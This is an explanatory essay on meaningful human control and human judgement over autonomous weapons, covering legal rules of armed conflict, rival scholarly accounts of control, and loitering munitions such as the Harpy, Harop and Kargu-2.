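# Human judgement and meaningful human control over loitering munitions, submarine-hunting vessels and drone swarms

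## What it means to judge an attack that a machine will carry out

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages (uses force against) targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A sea mine that explodes when a hull touches it fits this definition, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), classes such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. States began to regulate these mines in 1907, when they agreed that contact mines should become harmless once their users lost control of them.

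Most autonomous weapons in service today fire at missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians and while an operator watches. According to the ICRC, armed forces are now loosening those conditions. They are developing swarms, using artificial intelligence in targeting, and buying loitering munitions, expendable armed aircraft that wait or search over an area before diving on a target. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, meaning that people should have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. American officials speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Governments have argued over new rules for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they gave their experts in Geneva another two years, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

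With a rifle, the judgement and the shot nearly coincide. An autonomous weapon can put hours and many kilometres between them.

### One attack, step by step

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the operation in enough detail to tell which tasks were done by people and which by machines.

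Soldiers break an attack into steps, often called the "kill chain": find, identify, decide, strike, assess. Planners began the finding by picking the airfields. Once a drone had arrived, its camera and onboard vision software could pick out objects on the ground, and the software could do some of the identifying and rank the candidate targets. The operators decided what to attack, selecting the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drone could carry out the strike alone. If the radio link dropped, it could still adjust its flight path, and it detonated on impact without a command. Assessing means working out what the attack hit and whether to strike again. A person can do that from pictures, or software can compare images from before and after.

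So a machine may perform four of the five steps, but deciding is harder to assign to it. Software can trigger a strike when sensor data match a stored pattern, and some advocates of these weapons call that a decision. The ICRC replies that a human always makes the decision to attack, because a human launched the weapon. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty. If no operator in Spiderweb had picked targets on a screen, the last human decision would have come at launch, before anyone knew which aircraft a given drone would hit.

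### How one drone can belong to several categories

The most widespread definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not last.

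Under that wording, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous system can too, but its design lets the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Spiderweb drones, as Just Security describes them, were semi-autonomous.

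A semi-autonomous weapon may be heavily automated. Its software may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot, and steer the weapon to an already chosen target during the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). Whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on who selected the target, which is determined by how people use the weapon as well as by its design.

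Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The US Department of Defense counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on the crew's tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets they picked. If the crew fired the same missile down a road where they had seen nothing, hoping it would find a target, the missile would be selecting the target.

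A software setting can have the same effect. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700, drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed the Altius as supervised by an operator who can intervene, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the Altius could plausibly count as autonomous but reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous drone. If the manufacturer or the user removed the confirmation step, the aircraft would look the same from outside.

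The mission order can also leave the target unclear. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not qualify. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm (several drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves under a common order) against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Without any change to the software, an order to destroy those tanks has become close to an order to destroy any tanks in the area.

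*Target profiles* (2019), by the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". An artillery crew using the first kind picks a place and time because it believes the target will be there. Users of the second kind rely on a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. The pattern is weight for many landmines, sound for certain torpedoes, a heat shape for some anti-armour munitions, and a radar signature for some anti-missile systems.

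A profile rarely matches exactly what the user intends to attack. A mine that explodes under more than 10 kilograms will explode under a soldier, but also under a child or a goat. If the threshold is raised to 150 kilograms, the figure Article 36 uses for an anti-vehicle mine, fewer things will set it off, but a farm tractor still will. Designers can narrow a profile further, but a very narrow one may miss real targets whose data do not quite match. A crude profile needs tighter control over where the weapon operates. A weapon that responds to engine heat in general might be defensible in an empty desert, but it would endanger lorries on a road they share with armoured vehicles.

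People deal with the mismatch by setting limits of use before launch, which fix the area, duration, target types and number of strikes. A weapon with a mediocre profile that operates for ten minutes over a small patch of sea may be easier to answer for than one with an excellent profile that can roam for a day.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they can watch and stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The terms don't match exactly. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile chooses the target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous, but may have no way to call the missile back after firing.

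None of these labels measures the quality of the decision. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, the political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025) examines how militaries have designed and used automated air defences since the 1960s. In the French Crotale system, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has limited time to override it. Operators of such systems, whether in or on the loop, often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. They may have a poor grasp of the situation because they had nothing useful to do beforehand, and the system may be too complex for them to follow. Bode counts these difficulties among the factors in failures that brought down civilian airliners and killed friendly troops.

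An officer might spend a morning establishing that only enemy warships are moving in a strait, then launch a weapon that nobody can call back. The officer is out of the loop by the time of the strike, but may still have judged the attack better than an operator who pressed "approve" after two seconds, provided that no civilian vessel, such as a ferry, has entered the strait since the officer checked.

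### Three rules that call for judgement

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. It does not mention autonomous weapons by name or classify people by whether they are in, on or out of the loop. Three of its rules matter most here, and each depends partly on facts a sensor can register and partly on facts someone has to interpret.

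Distinction is the rule that people may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A sonar can register the acoustic signature of a type of enemy submarine, and the ICRC accepts that a merchant ship is less likely to set off a weapon that uses such a signature as its target profile. A camera can likewise register the outline of a utility truck, but it takes interpretation to decide whether the truck is carrying soldiers to the front or a family away from it. The answer may change within a day, since a requisitioned truck is a lawful target only while the army is using it for a purpose such as carrying soldiers.

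People are even harder to judge, because a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor data as one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to talk. The ICRC infers from such cases that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It acknowledges that states disagree about how much of this follows from existing law.

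The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A heat sensor could detect six people standing beside a radar, but it cannot measure the military advantage of destroying the radar, which depends on the wider battle. The same radar may matter a great deal on the eve of an air raid and hardly at all a week later. Legal opinion also differs over what to weigh. Several states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole and not strike by strike. The ICRC allows this for, say, a group of loitering weapons sent against the radars of a single air-defence system, provided the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes have no such connection, the attacker must justify each one separately.

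Precautions in attack are the practical steps that commanders must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that reduce the harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A sensor can register that a large vehicle has entered the area since launch, but somebody has to work out whether it is a school bus and whether its arrival means calling off the attack. The ICRC argues that, when choosing a weapon, a commander may also be obliged to use one that allows a person to intervene, if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. On its reading, a self-deactivation timer is not enough by itself to meet the duty.

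### Approval, launch and strike

People can exercise judgement over such a weapon at three moments, and they know different things at each.

The earliest judgement comes when a state decides whether to approve a weapon. When states party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, develop or acquire a new weapon, they must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have time, test data and access to engineers, but they assess the weapon's normal or expected use and cannot know the circumstances of a particular attack. Their verdict can also go out of date. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how the weapon selects targets.

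When activating the weapon, a commander can know the place, the enemy, the weather and the likely whereabouts of civilians, and can set limits on its use accordingly. The commander still does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore requires the commander to be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes that a reasonable person could foresee. Nobody can do that for a large area over a long time, so strict limits of use are needed to keep the number of possible strikes small.

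This demand rests on a disputed point of law. The ICRC maintains that an attack begins at activation, but acknowledges that others disagree. It argues, among other things, that people must make the legal assessments and that, with an autonomous weapon, they can do so only before activation. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that flies beyond contact, but weaker for a supervised one, whose operator can keep assessing after activation. The ICRC itself wants designers to preserve that ability. Its comparison with mines may be a better argument. Under a 1996 protocol, several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine, long before anybody steps on it.

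The last moment for judgement is the strike. An operator with a working link can see the truck and whatever is next to it, which neither the reviewer nor the commander could. But time is shortest and communications are most fragile at this point, and some weapons allow no human judgement here at all. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on limits for autonomous weapons, argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use, and that armed forces may therefore have to design and use these weapons at human speed. If that is true in every case, weapons that finish an attack out of contact would be hard to justify. But it may be true only where the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful are likely to change between launch and strike.

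The facts that make a target lawful change at different rates. A submarine that was a lawful target when a commander launched a weapon will very probably still be one an hour later, but a truck outside a town may not be. When a human judgement has to be made may therefore depend on the weapon and where it is used.

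## Rival accounts of what makes human control meaningful

People who agree that somebody must control an attack may still disagree about what that control consists of. The weapons-policy group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), a report for the arms-control group ICRAC, note an earlier use in a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare, but credit Article 36 with making the idea central to the discussion. Article 36 wanted a definition of such control over "individual attacks", but Wood (2026) complains in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the group gave only a passing idea of what this would require.

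Diplomats took an interest in the phrase "meaningful human control" anyway. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that officials could understand it without technical training, and that it was ambiguous enough for governments with opposed positions to use. The phrase also let diplomats argue about what people ought to do instead of where automation ends and autonomy begins.

Sensor-fuzed munitions, which are already in service, help to show where the accounts differ. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes how they work. A crew chooses an area and fires a projectile at it, and nobody can intervene after launch. The projectile releases two smaller munitions there. Each detonates if its sensors detect an object that matches a stored target profile, and otherwise destroys itself.

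Suppose the profile matches armoured vehicles but sometimes also matches a bulldozer. A crew fires one round over a desert without civilians, where reconnaissance a few minutes earlier showed only enemy armour. The crew fires another over a town where enemy tanks stand among buses and building machinery.

### What the person must know and be able to do

Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. To meet the demand for human control, an armed force therefore needs an operator who understands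 the situation.

Roff and Moyes name four elements of control. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. This includes failing safely and letting users find out its current goals and constraints. Second, users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology, and the place where it will operate. Third, human action must be timely. Someone must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and a person, a process or another system must be able to intervene in time. Depending on the technology, "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. Fourth, identifiable people and the organisations that produced the system must be accountable for what happens.

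This control has to apply to the individual attack, because the law requires somebody to take precautions at that level. A general's approval of a campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a human order and a fresh legal judgement. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If one attack could cover a whole province for a week, the commander would know almost nothing about the places where the weapon might strike. Yet they concede that a single attack may include strikes on several objects, and that the law sets no exact limit on how far apart these strikes may be in distance or time.

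The round over the desert does well on these tests. The crew knows the weapon and the area, its information is fresh, and the munition is active only briefly. Nobody can intervene, though self-destruction may count as the sort of built-in safeguard Roff and Moyes allow. Over the town, the crew cannot know what is in every street, so it can hardly predict what the munition will hit. Roff and Moyes set no threshold for how predictable a weapon must be, because they regard that as a political choice.

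### Reasons and intentions

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018, which Wood quotes. Under "tracking", the system must respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under "tracing", its actions must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. An ambulance, for example, gives a crew a strong reason not to fire. To test for tracking, one would ask whether a munition that attacks a tank would behave differently if an ambulance were there instead. To test for tracing, one would ask whether anyone involved understood what the munition would do in either case.

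Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons will not satisfy tracking because, in their view, such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust flexibly enough to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. If so, the munition is not under meaningful control over either the desert or the town, however well the crew understood it. But their conclusion about the desert can be challenged on their own terms. Wood points out that the morally relevant facts can include plain ones, such as that an object is a tank. If the desert contains only armour, a munition that responds to armour may respond to nearly every reason that matters there, though not to a tank crew's attempt to surrender.

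Wood rejects the tracking condition altogether, using the example of an office thermostat. If a visiting colleague may fall ill in the cold, the occupant has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. An occupant who forgets to adjust it has neglected a duty, but the thermostat was still under control. For Wood, a weapon is under meaningful control when it extends the user's will. The user must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and can narrow the possible outcomes by choosing the place, time, sensors and targets.

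Surprisingly, this account implies that in the town example, a crew that knows the munition may confuse bulldozers with tanks, and fires anyway, still controls it. Firing is probably wrong because the crew uses its control badly, like someone who shoots blindly into the air. The crew is therefore to blame, as most people would say. But the account also makes "meaningful control" a weak safeguard, since a competent commander could exercise it while launching an indiscriminate attack, which other rules would have to forbid.

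The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre took a related view in a 2015 primer. In a passage that Wood quotes, they describe human control as ensuring that weapons "are used effectively and as intended", a task armed forces have faced since the bow and arrow. A weapon can meet this standard without anyone watching at the moment of impact. The munition would probably meet it over the desert by doing what the crew intended, but over the town it could easily fail by destroying something they never meant to hit.

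### Control that varies with the weapon and the place

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that earlier proposals go wrong by prescribing one kind of control for every weapon. They begin with what control is for. A human being should catch malfunctions before they turn into unlawful attacks, should be there to bear legal responsibility, and should be the one who decides about other people's lives, bodies and property. How much involvement this takes will vary, so they adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most human control to least:

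1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects targets and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

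Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, each a rule specifying the mission, setting and way of working for which less human control is enough. Level 3 might suffice for targets that planners have already located, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 4 would be acceptable only for defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Capabilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or swarming, are strong reasons to return to levels 1 and 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard level 5 as incompatible with meaningful control, unless the limits of space and time are so tight that a person reliably chooses the target.

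A sensor-fuzed munition looks like a level 5 weapon wherever the crew fires it, but a similar case has been put at level 1. In that case, an operator fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks, and the munitions coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini chose level 1 because the operator defined the target in such detail that the decision was clearly the operator's. By the same reasoning, a crew firing over the desert probably passes if it identified a column and fired at that column.

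If the crew only expected to find armour somewhere in the area, the case resembles that of the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches a "kill box" that the operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this borderline but would not exempt it, because the missile, not the operator, appears to choose which object it hits. They add that the Royal Air Force asked in 2007 for a modification that let people select targets by laser, because the earlier, purely autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. Even in a desert without civilians, they want a person to approve attacks on vehicles with people inside, so that the person can check whether the occupants are wounded or surrendering. Over the town, the default applies, and a person has to choose the target.

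*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, combines three kinds of limit rather than ranking human roles. Limits on the weapon include limits on its use that people set before launch, restrictions on its effects, and safeguards in case it malfunctions. Limits on the environment keep civilians away, for instance with an exclusion zone at sea or barriers and warnings on land. Limits on the relation between person and machine ensure that somebody can supervise the weapon and intervene if necessary. The right mix should leave the user reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in that particular place and able to exercise judgement and intent in that particular attack.

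The user may need more of one kind of limit when another falls short. Over the desert, the absence of civilians, a target profile limited to armour and a short active life may make up for the lack of a communication link to the munition. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that users can sufficiently control the environment in populated areas, and they call for additional measures there. The crew firing over the town cannot add any, because it cannot supervise the munition or call it off.

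These accounts differ less about the town than about the desert. All of them give reasons not to fire over the town. Wood would say that the crew was misusing its control, while most of the others imply that it did not have enough. Over the desert, they differ on whether a person must choose the particular vehicle, as Amoroso and Tamburrini normally require, or only the conditions under which the munition may strike whatever vehicle it finds.

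### Whether the term is too vague to regulate by

Musco Eklund compared how states and campaigners define meaningful human control and found that most want users to limit the context of use, understand the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to predict what it will do. They disagree on how to apply these elements. iPRAW, an expert panel on autonomous weapons, asked that people be able to intervene at any point. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted direct control "at all times", whereas Article 36 asked only for a potential for timely intervention. A sensor-fuzed munition fails the two stricter requirements even over an empty desert, but might meet Article 36's.

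It is also unclear whose understanding counts. An operator may know little about why headquarters picked a target, while the military organisation as a whole knows a good deal. Some governments do not specify whether they want control over the weapon, over each attack or over the effects. Musco Eklund concluded in 2020 that nobody had yet defined meaningful human control well enough to base regulation on it.

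Roff and Moyes argue that the word "meaningful" merely marks work that policymakers still have to do, and they expect governments to argue about how much predictability or information is sufficient. The law of armed conflict already contains open standards, such as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm, and commanders apply them without a numerical threshold. But Roff and Moyes also argue that demanding compliance with existing law is not enough, because users of new technology can reinterpret a word like "attack"; those users could reinterpret "meaningful" just as easily.

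The objection is therefore strong against a treaty that contained only the phrase itself, but weaker against the detailed exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, or against limits on area and duration, which an officer can check. Musco Eklund herself considers the recurring elements a useful starting point and doubts that a technical definition of autonomy would work better.

### Weapons that a strict reading would forbid

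Wood accuses some advocates of proposing a ban in disguise. If control means that a person directly controls every individual attack, then no weapon that selects targets while out of contact can meet the requirement. The rule would ban anti-missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles, both of which often work without a human in or on the loop. It might even ban weapons that scatter several warheads, if each impact counted as an attack. Sweden raised a similar difficulty in Geneva, noting that many uncontroversial weapons offer no way to call off an attack after launch. Wood thinks such a reading defeats the purpose of the principle, which ought to guide how people design and use autonomous weapons, because it cannot guide the use of weapons that it forbids altogether.

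A strict reading could also allow attacks that involve very little human thought. Wood describes software that recommends targets to an analyst, who comes to trust its advice over his or her own judgement. The analyst approves every strike but has in effect left the decision to the software. Boulanin and colleagues, who defend human control, also warn that if people only rubber-stamp a machine's calculation, a supposedly remote-controlled weapon is effectively autonomous.

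Human Rights Watch took the strict position, arguing in a 2016 passage that Wood quotes that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful control. Wood attributes the same position to Roff and Moyes, which is harder to justify. They insist on a human order for each new attack, but they accept that one attack may include several strikes and that another system may intervene. Wood also reports Roff's later statement, from 2024, that meaningful human control was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons. Whether Roff and Moyes's account forbids the munition over the desert depends mostly on how broadly one defines an attack.

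Amoroso and Tamburrini answer the objection by making exceptions for defensive systems. These exceptions cover Iron Dome but leave doubts about some offensive weapons that armies already use, including any munition that a crew fires into an area without first identifying the vehicles there.

### Control or judgement

American officials prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". On Musco Eklund's account of their position, people decide to use force when they activate a weapon, so a weapon that then selects its own target has not taken over anyone's decision. People can make the necessary legal assessments at activation, they argue, provided that the weapon works reliably enough to carry out their intentions, and the law does not require the weapon to make those assessments itself. If this is right, the quality of the person's judgement is what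 matters, and control of the machine after launch is one possible means of acting on it. In a 2018 working paper quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, the United States denied that there was "a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context.

On this view, the crew over the desert may have done all it needed to before firing. In the town case, sound judgement would probably mean choosing another weapon.

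The ICRC replied in 2019 that using autonomy to carry out a commander's intentions does not adequately capture the human control that the law requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that such use of autonomy might leave a state unable to fulfil its continuing duty of care towards civilians, which requires that its people can still influence events. For example, a crew that learns of an approaching bus cannot intervene once the munition is beyond its control.

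States' positions do not divide neatly between the terms "meaningful human control" and "human judgment". Official Dutch advisers endorsed "meaningful human control" in 2015, but under the Dutch approach commanders exercise it when they plan an attack, which is close to the American view. Sweden also accepts that people can exercise it before launch. China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that both terms were too general and needed further work.

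Not all American military lawyers prefer their government's term. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should make meaningful human control the guiding standard for artificial intelligence in targeting. He thinks the department already applies such a standard, but in a disjointed way. He objects to talk of humans in or on "the loop", partly because whether someone is in or on it depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on it if the loop covers just speed and distance.

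Negotiators in Geneva have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which keeps both words. Boulanin and colleagues regard the competing phrases as expressions of the same concern. The choice between them may matter little for a munition that lands soon after launch. It matters more for a weapon that stays in the air for hours, because a person can finish judging before launch but may need to keep control for as long as the weapon can strike.

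## Harpy, Harop and Kargu-2: loitering munitions that search for a target

The hours a loitering munition spends in the air can improve or undermine the judgement behind an attack. *Loitering Munitions* (2017), a short guide from the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York, counts the waiting as an advantage because it gives the person doing the targeting time to decide when and what to strike. This holds if the weapon has a camera and somebody is watching the picture. If nobody is watching, the last human look at the area becomes more out of date with each hour.

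Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, which can search for radars and attack them without human supervision, and the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can choose the target and call off the attack.

### What the person who launches a Harpy can know

The Harpy dates from the 1980s and early 1990s. It was designed to destroy air-defence radars that an attacker knew were in an area but could not locate exactly, because their crews could move them. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how it works. The Harpy's crew sets a loitering area and the radio-frequency bands that will count as a match. The weapon flies there, circles, and scans for radar emissions. If it detects a match, it can home in on the source and destroy it without human supervision. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can automatically break off the attack and return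 to circling. IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours.

IAI's *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) calls the current model "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and lists "Fire and Forget" among its selling points. Few weapons in service fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system so closely, but Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any armed force has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. In the early 2000s, IAI also developed a data link so that people could designate targets for the Harpy remotely.

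Suppose a commander uses a Harpy without supervising it. Intelligence places three mobile radars in a valley, and the commander launches the Harpy at six in the morning to clear the way for an air raid at nine. The commander has judged that the enemy has radars there, that destroying any of them would help the raid, and that nothing civilian in the valley transmits in the chosen frequency bands. Much of this will stay true for hours. An air-defence radar is military by nature and remains so when its crew moves it.

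At one in the afternoon, an enemy radar crew that has moved next to a clinic switches on its radar, and the Harpy dives at it. The commander had decided to destroy a radar somewhere in the valley that day, but the crew determined which radar the Harpy would attack, and where and when, by switching it on. The strike may gain very little because the raid is already over, and the Harpy's seeker cannot detect the clinic because it measures radio emissions.

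The commander could have dealt with some of this beforehand by ending the search at nine or drawing the loitering area to exclude the clinic. Without such limits, the launch is defensible only if a strike beside the clinic in the afternoon would be defensible.

### What the Harop's camera adds

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It has an electro-optical and infrared camera and a two-way data link. The two weapons divide the work with people differently:

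| Stage | Harpy, used unsupervised | Harop, used as IAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The crew sets the loitering area and the radar frequencies | The crew sets a holding area |
| While circling | The weapon scans for emissions | An operator watches the video and can send the weapon elsewhere |
| Selecting the target | A matching emission triggers the attack | The operator picks a target from the video |
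| During the attack | The attack can break off if the radar goes silent | The operator can abort, then attack again with the same weapon |

The operator of a Harop over the valley could see the clinic if the link held and the picture was clear. The operator would also know that the raid had finished. So at the moment of the strike, a person using the Harop can judge most of what the Harpy's commander had to guess at launch.

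However, having a camera does not mean that anyone uses it this way. Bode and Watts list the Harop among anti-radiation weapons, which are built mainly to attack radars, and note that it too can home in on radar emissions.

The Mini Harpy, a smaller and newer weapon, carries both a radar seeker and cameras. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets of all types, and the ability to abort an attack and try again. According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, IAI says it designed the weapon to give operators "control up to the last moment". These claims are compatible, because an operator may be able to stop any attack and still let the weapon search and strike by itself. Someone who saw only the strike could not tell whether an operator had controlled it or the weapon had acted by itself.

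### What Bode and Watts found in 24 weapons

Bode and Watts wanted to know whether weapons like these have already lowered the standard of human control that armed forces accept. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries, eight of them Israeli and four American. At least 16 states have acquired these munitions. Their public sources were manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry statements, press reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts.

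Bode and Watts wrote a description of each weapon, covering what it can do automatically when flying and attacking and what its operator does. They deliberately did not code autonomous functions numerically, as some earlier researchers had. They then sorted the weapons by main target into those for use against radars, against armour, and against soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. The headings in their table give 3, 8 and 13 weapons, but the lists beside them name 3, 9 and 12. The slip matters little, since many of these weapons take interchangeable warheads and could go in more than one group.

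Bode and Watts picked the 24 weapons to include leading manufacturers, newer ones and weapons with a combat record, so the totals apply only to this selection. As of April 2023, all 24 appeared to have some automatic navigation, and at least eight were said to have software that recognises targets or objects. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Manufacturers advertised most of the 24 as needing a person's approval to strike, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort.

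Bode and Watts are mainly concerned about uncertainty over when, where and against what these weapons will use force. Crews can launch many of them without knowing the time or place of the attack. In a shorter article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, they write that current anti-personnel models can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and have a range of between 5 and 50 kilometres. The early weapons attacked radars, whereas many later ones attack vehicles and soldiers. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas.

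The article also states that 14 of the 24 have "anti-personnel target profiles". The full study supports only the narrower claim that 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people. A weapon can carry such a warhead without having any software for finding people.

Bode and Watts also treat range too readily as a measure of the area at risk. A 50-kilometre radius encloses about 7,850 square kilometres, but a crew would normally set a much smaller search area. A careless or reckless user could extend the danger to the full radius.

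They conclude that automation already appears to have reduced the quality of human control over particular targeting decisions. This depends on which weapons are being compared. An infantryman who can watch a target through a loitering munition's camera and abort the attack has more control than a mortar crew, which cannot call back a shell. The conclusion is more convincing for a weapon that searches for a target by itself, because its operator may not know where it will strike, while a mortar crew knows where its shell should land.

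### "An operator approves each strike"

Manufacturers reply that a person makes the decision to attack. DefendTex, which makes the small Drone40, promises that its systems will never attack without authorisation and confirmation from a person. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, reports a similar claim by the American firm AeroVironment about its Switchblade 300, which soldiers carry in a backpack. The company says operators must approve each strike and can call it off if, say, a civilian walks into the area.

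According to British military doctrine, the United Kingdom has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any. Yet the British military has ordered the Switchblade 300. The order is consistent with the doctrine if an operator always approves the strike. But officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, have said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". This suggests that the approval step may depend more on software and orders than on technical limits.

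Public evidence does little to show whether that approval step was in place. A brochure shows what a company claims to sell, and the company has reasons to exaggerate a weapon's abilities to customers and play them down to diplomats. Wreckage can reveal a camera, a seeker or a type of warhead, and video of an attack shows what the weapon hit. None of this evidence shows whether a person chose the target, because the approval step may be only a software setting, as with Anduril's Altius.

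In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all Israeli designs. Analysts could list destroyed Armenian tanks, radars and trucks from published images, but those images generally did not show which type of loitering munition had hit a given vehicle, let alone what the munition's operator had been doing.

Watts concedes that this limits his own research. He writes that outsiders can form a general idea of how a weapon could use autonomy but usually cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. He wants governments to disclose more, as the United States did when it explained to diplomats in Geneva what people and software each do in C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds. Such a briefing would make the official procedure public. An investigator checking whether a crew followed it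 in a particular attack would still need the software settings, the operator's log and the rules of engagement, which the attacking force usually holds.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo. The claim concerns the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, with a range of ten kilometres and about half an hour of flying time.

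The paragraph concerns a 2020 offensive in which forces of the Tripoli-based government, backed by Turkey, drove back those of General Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down and attacked supply convoys and retreating troops. It described the autonomous systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

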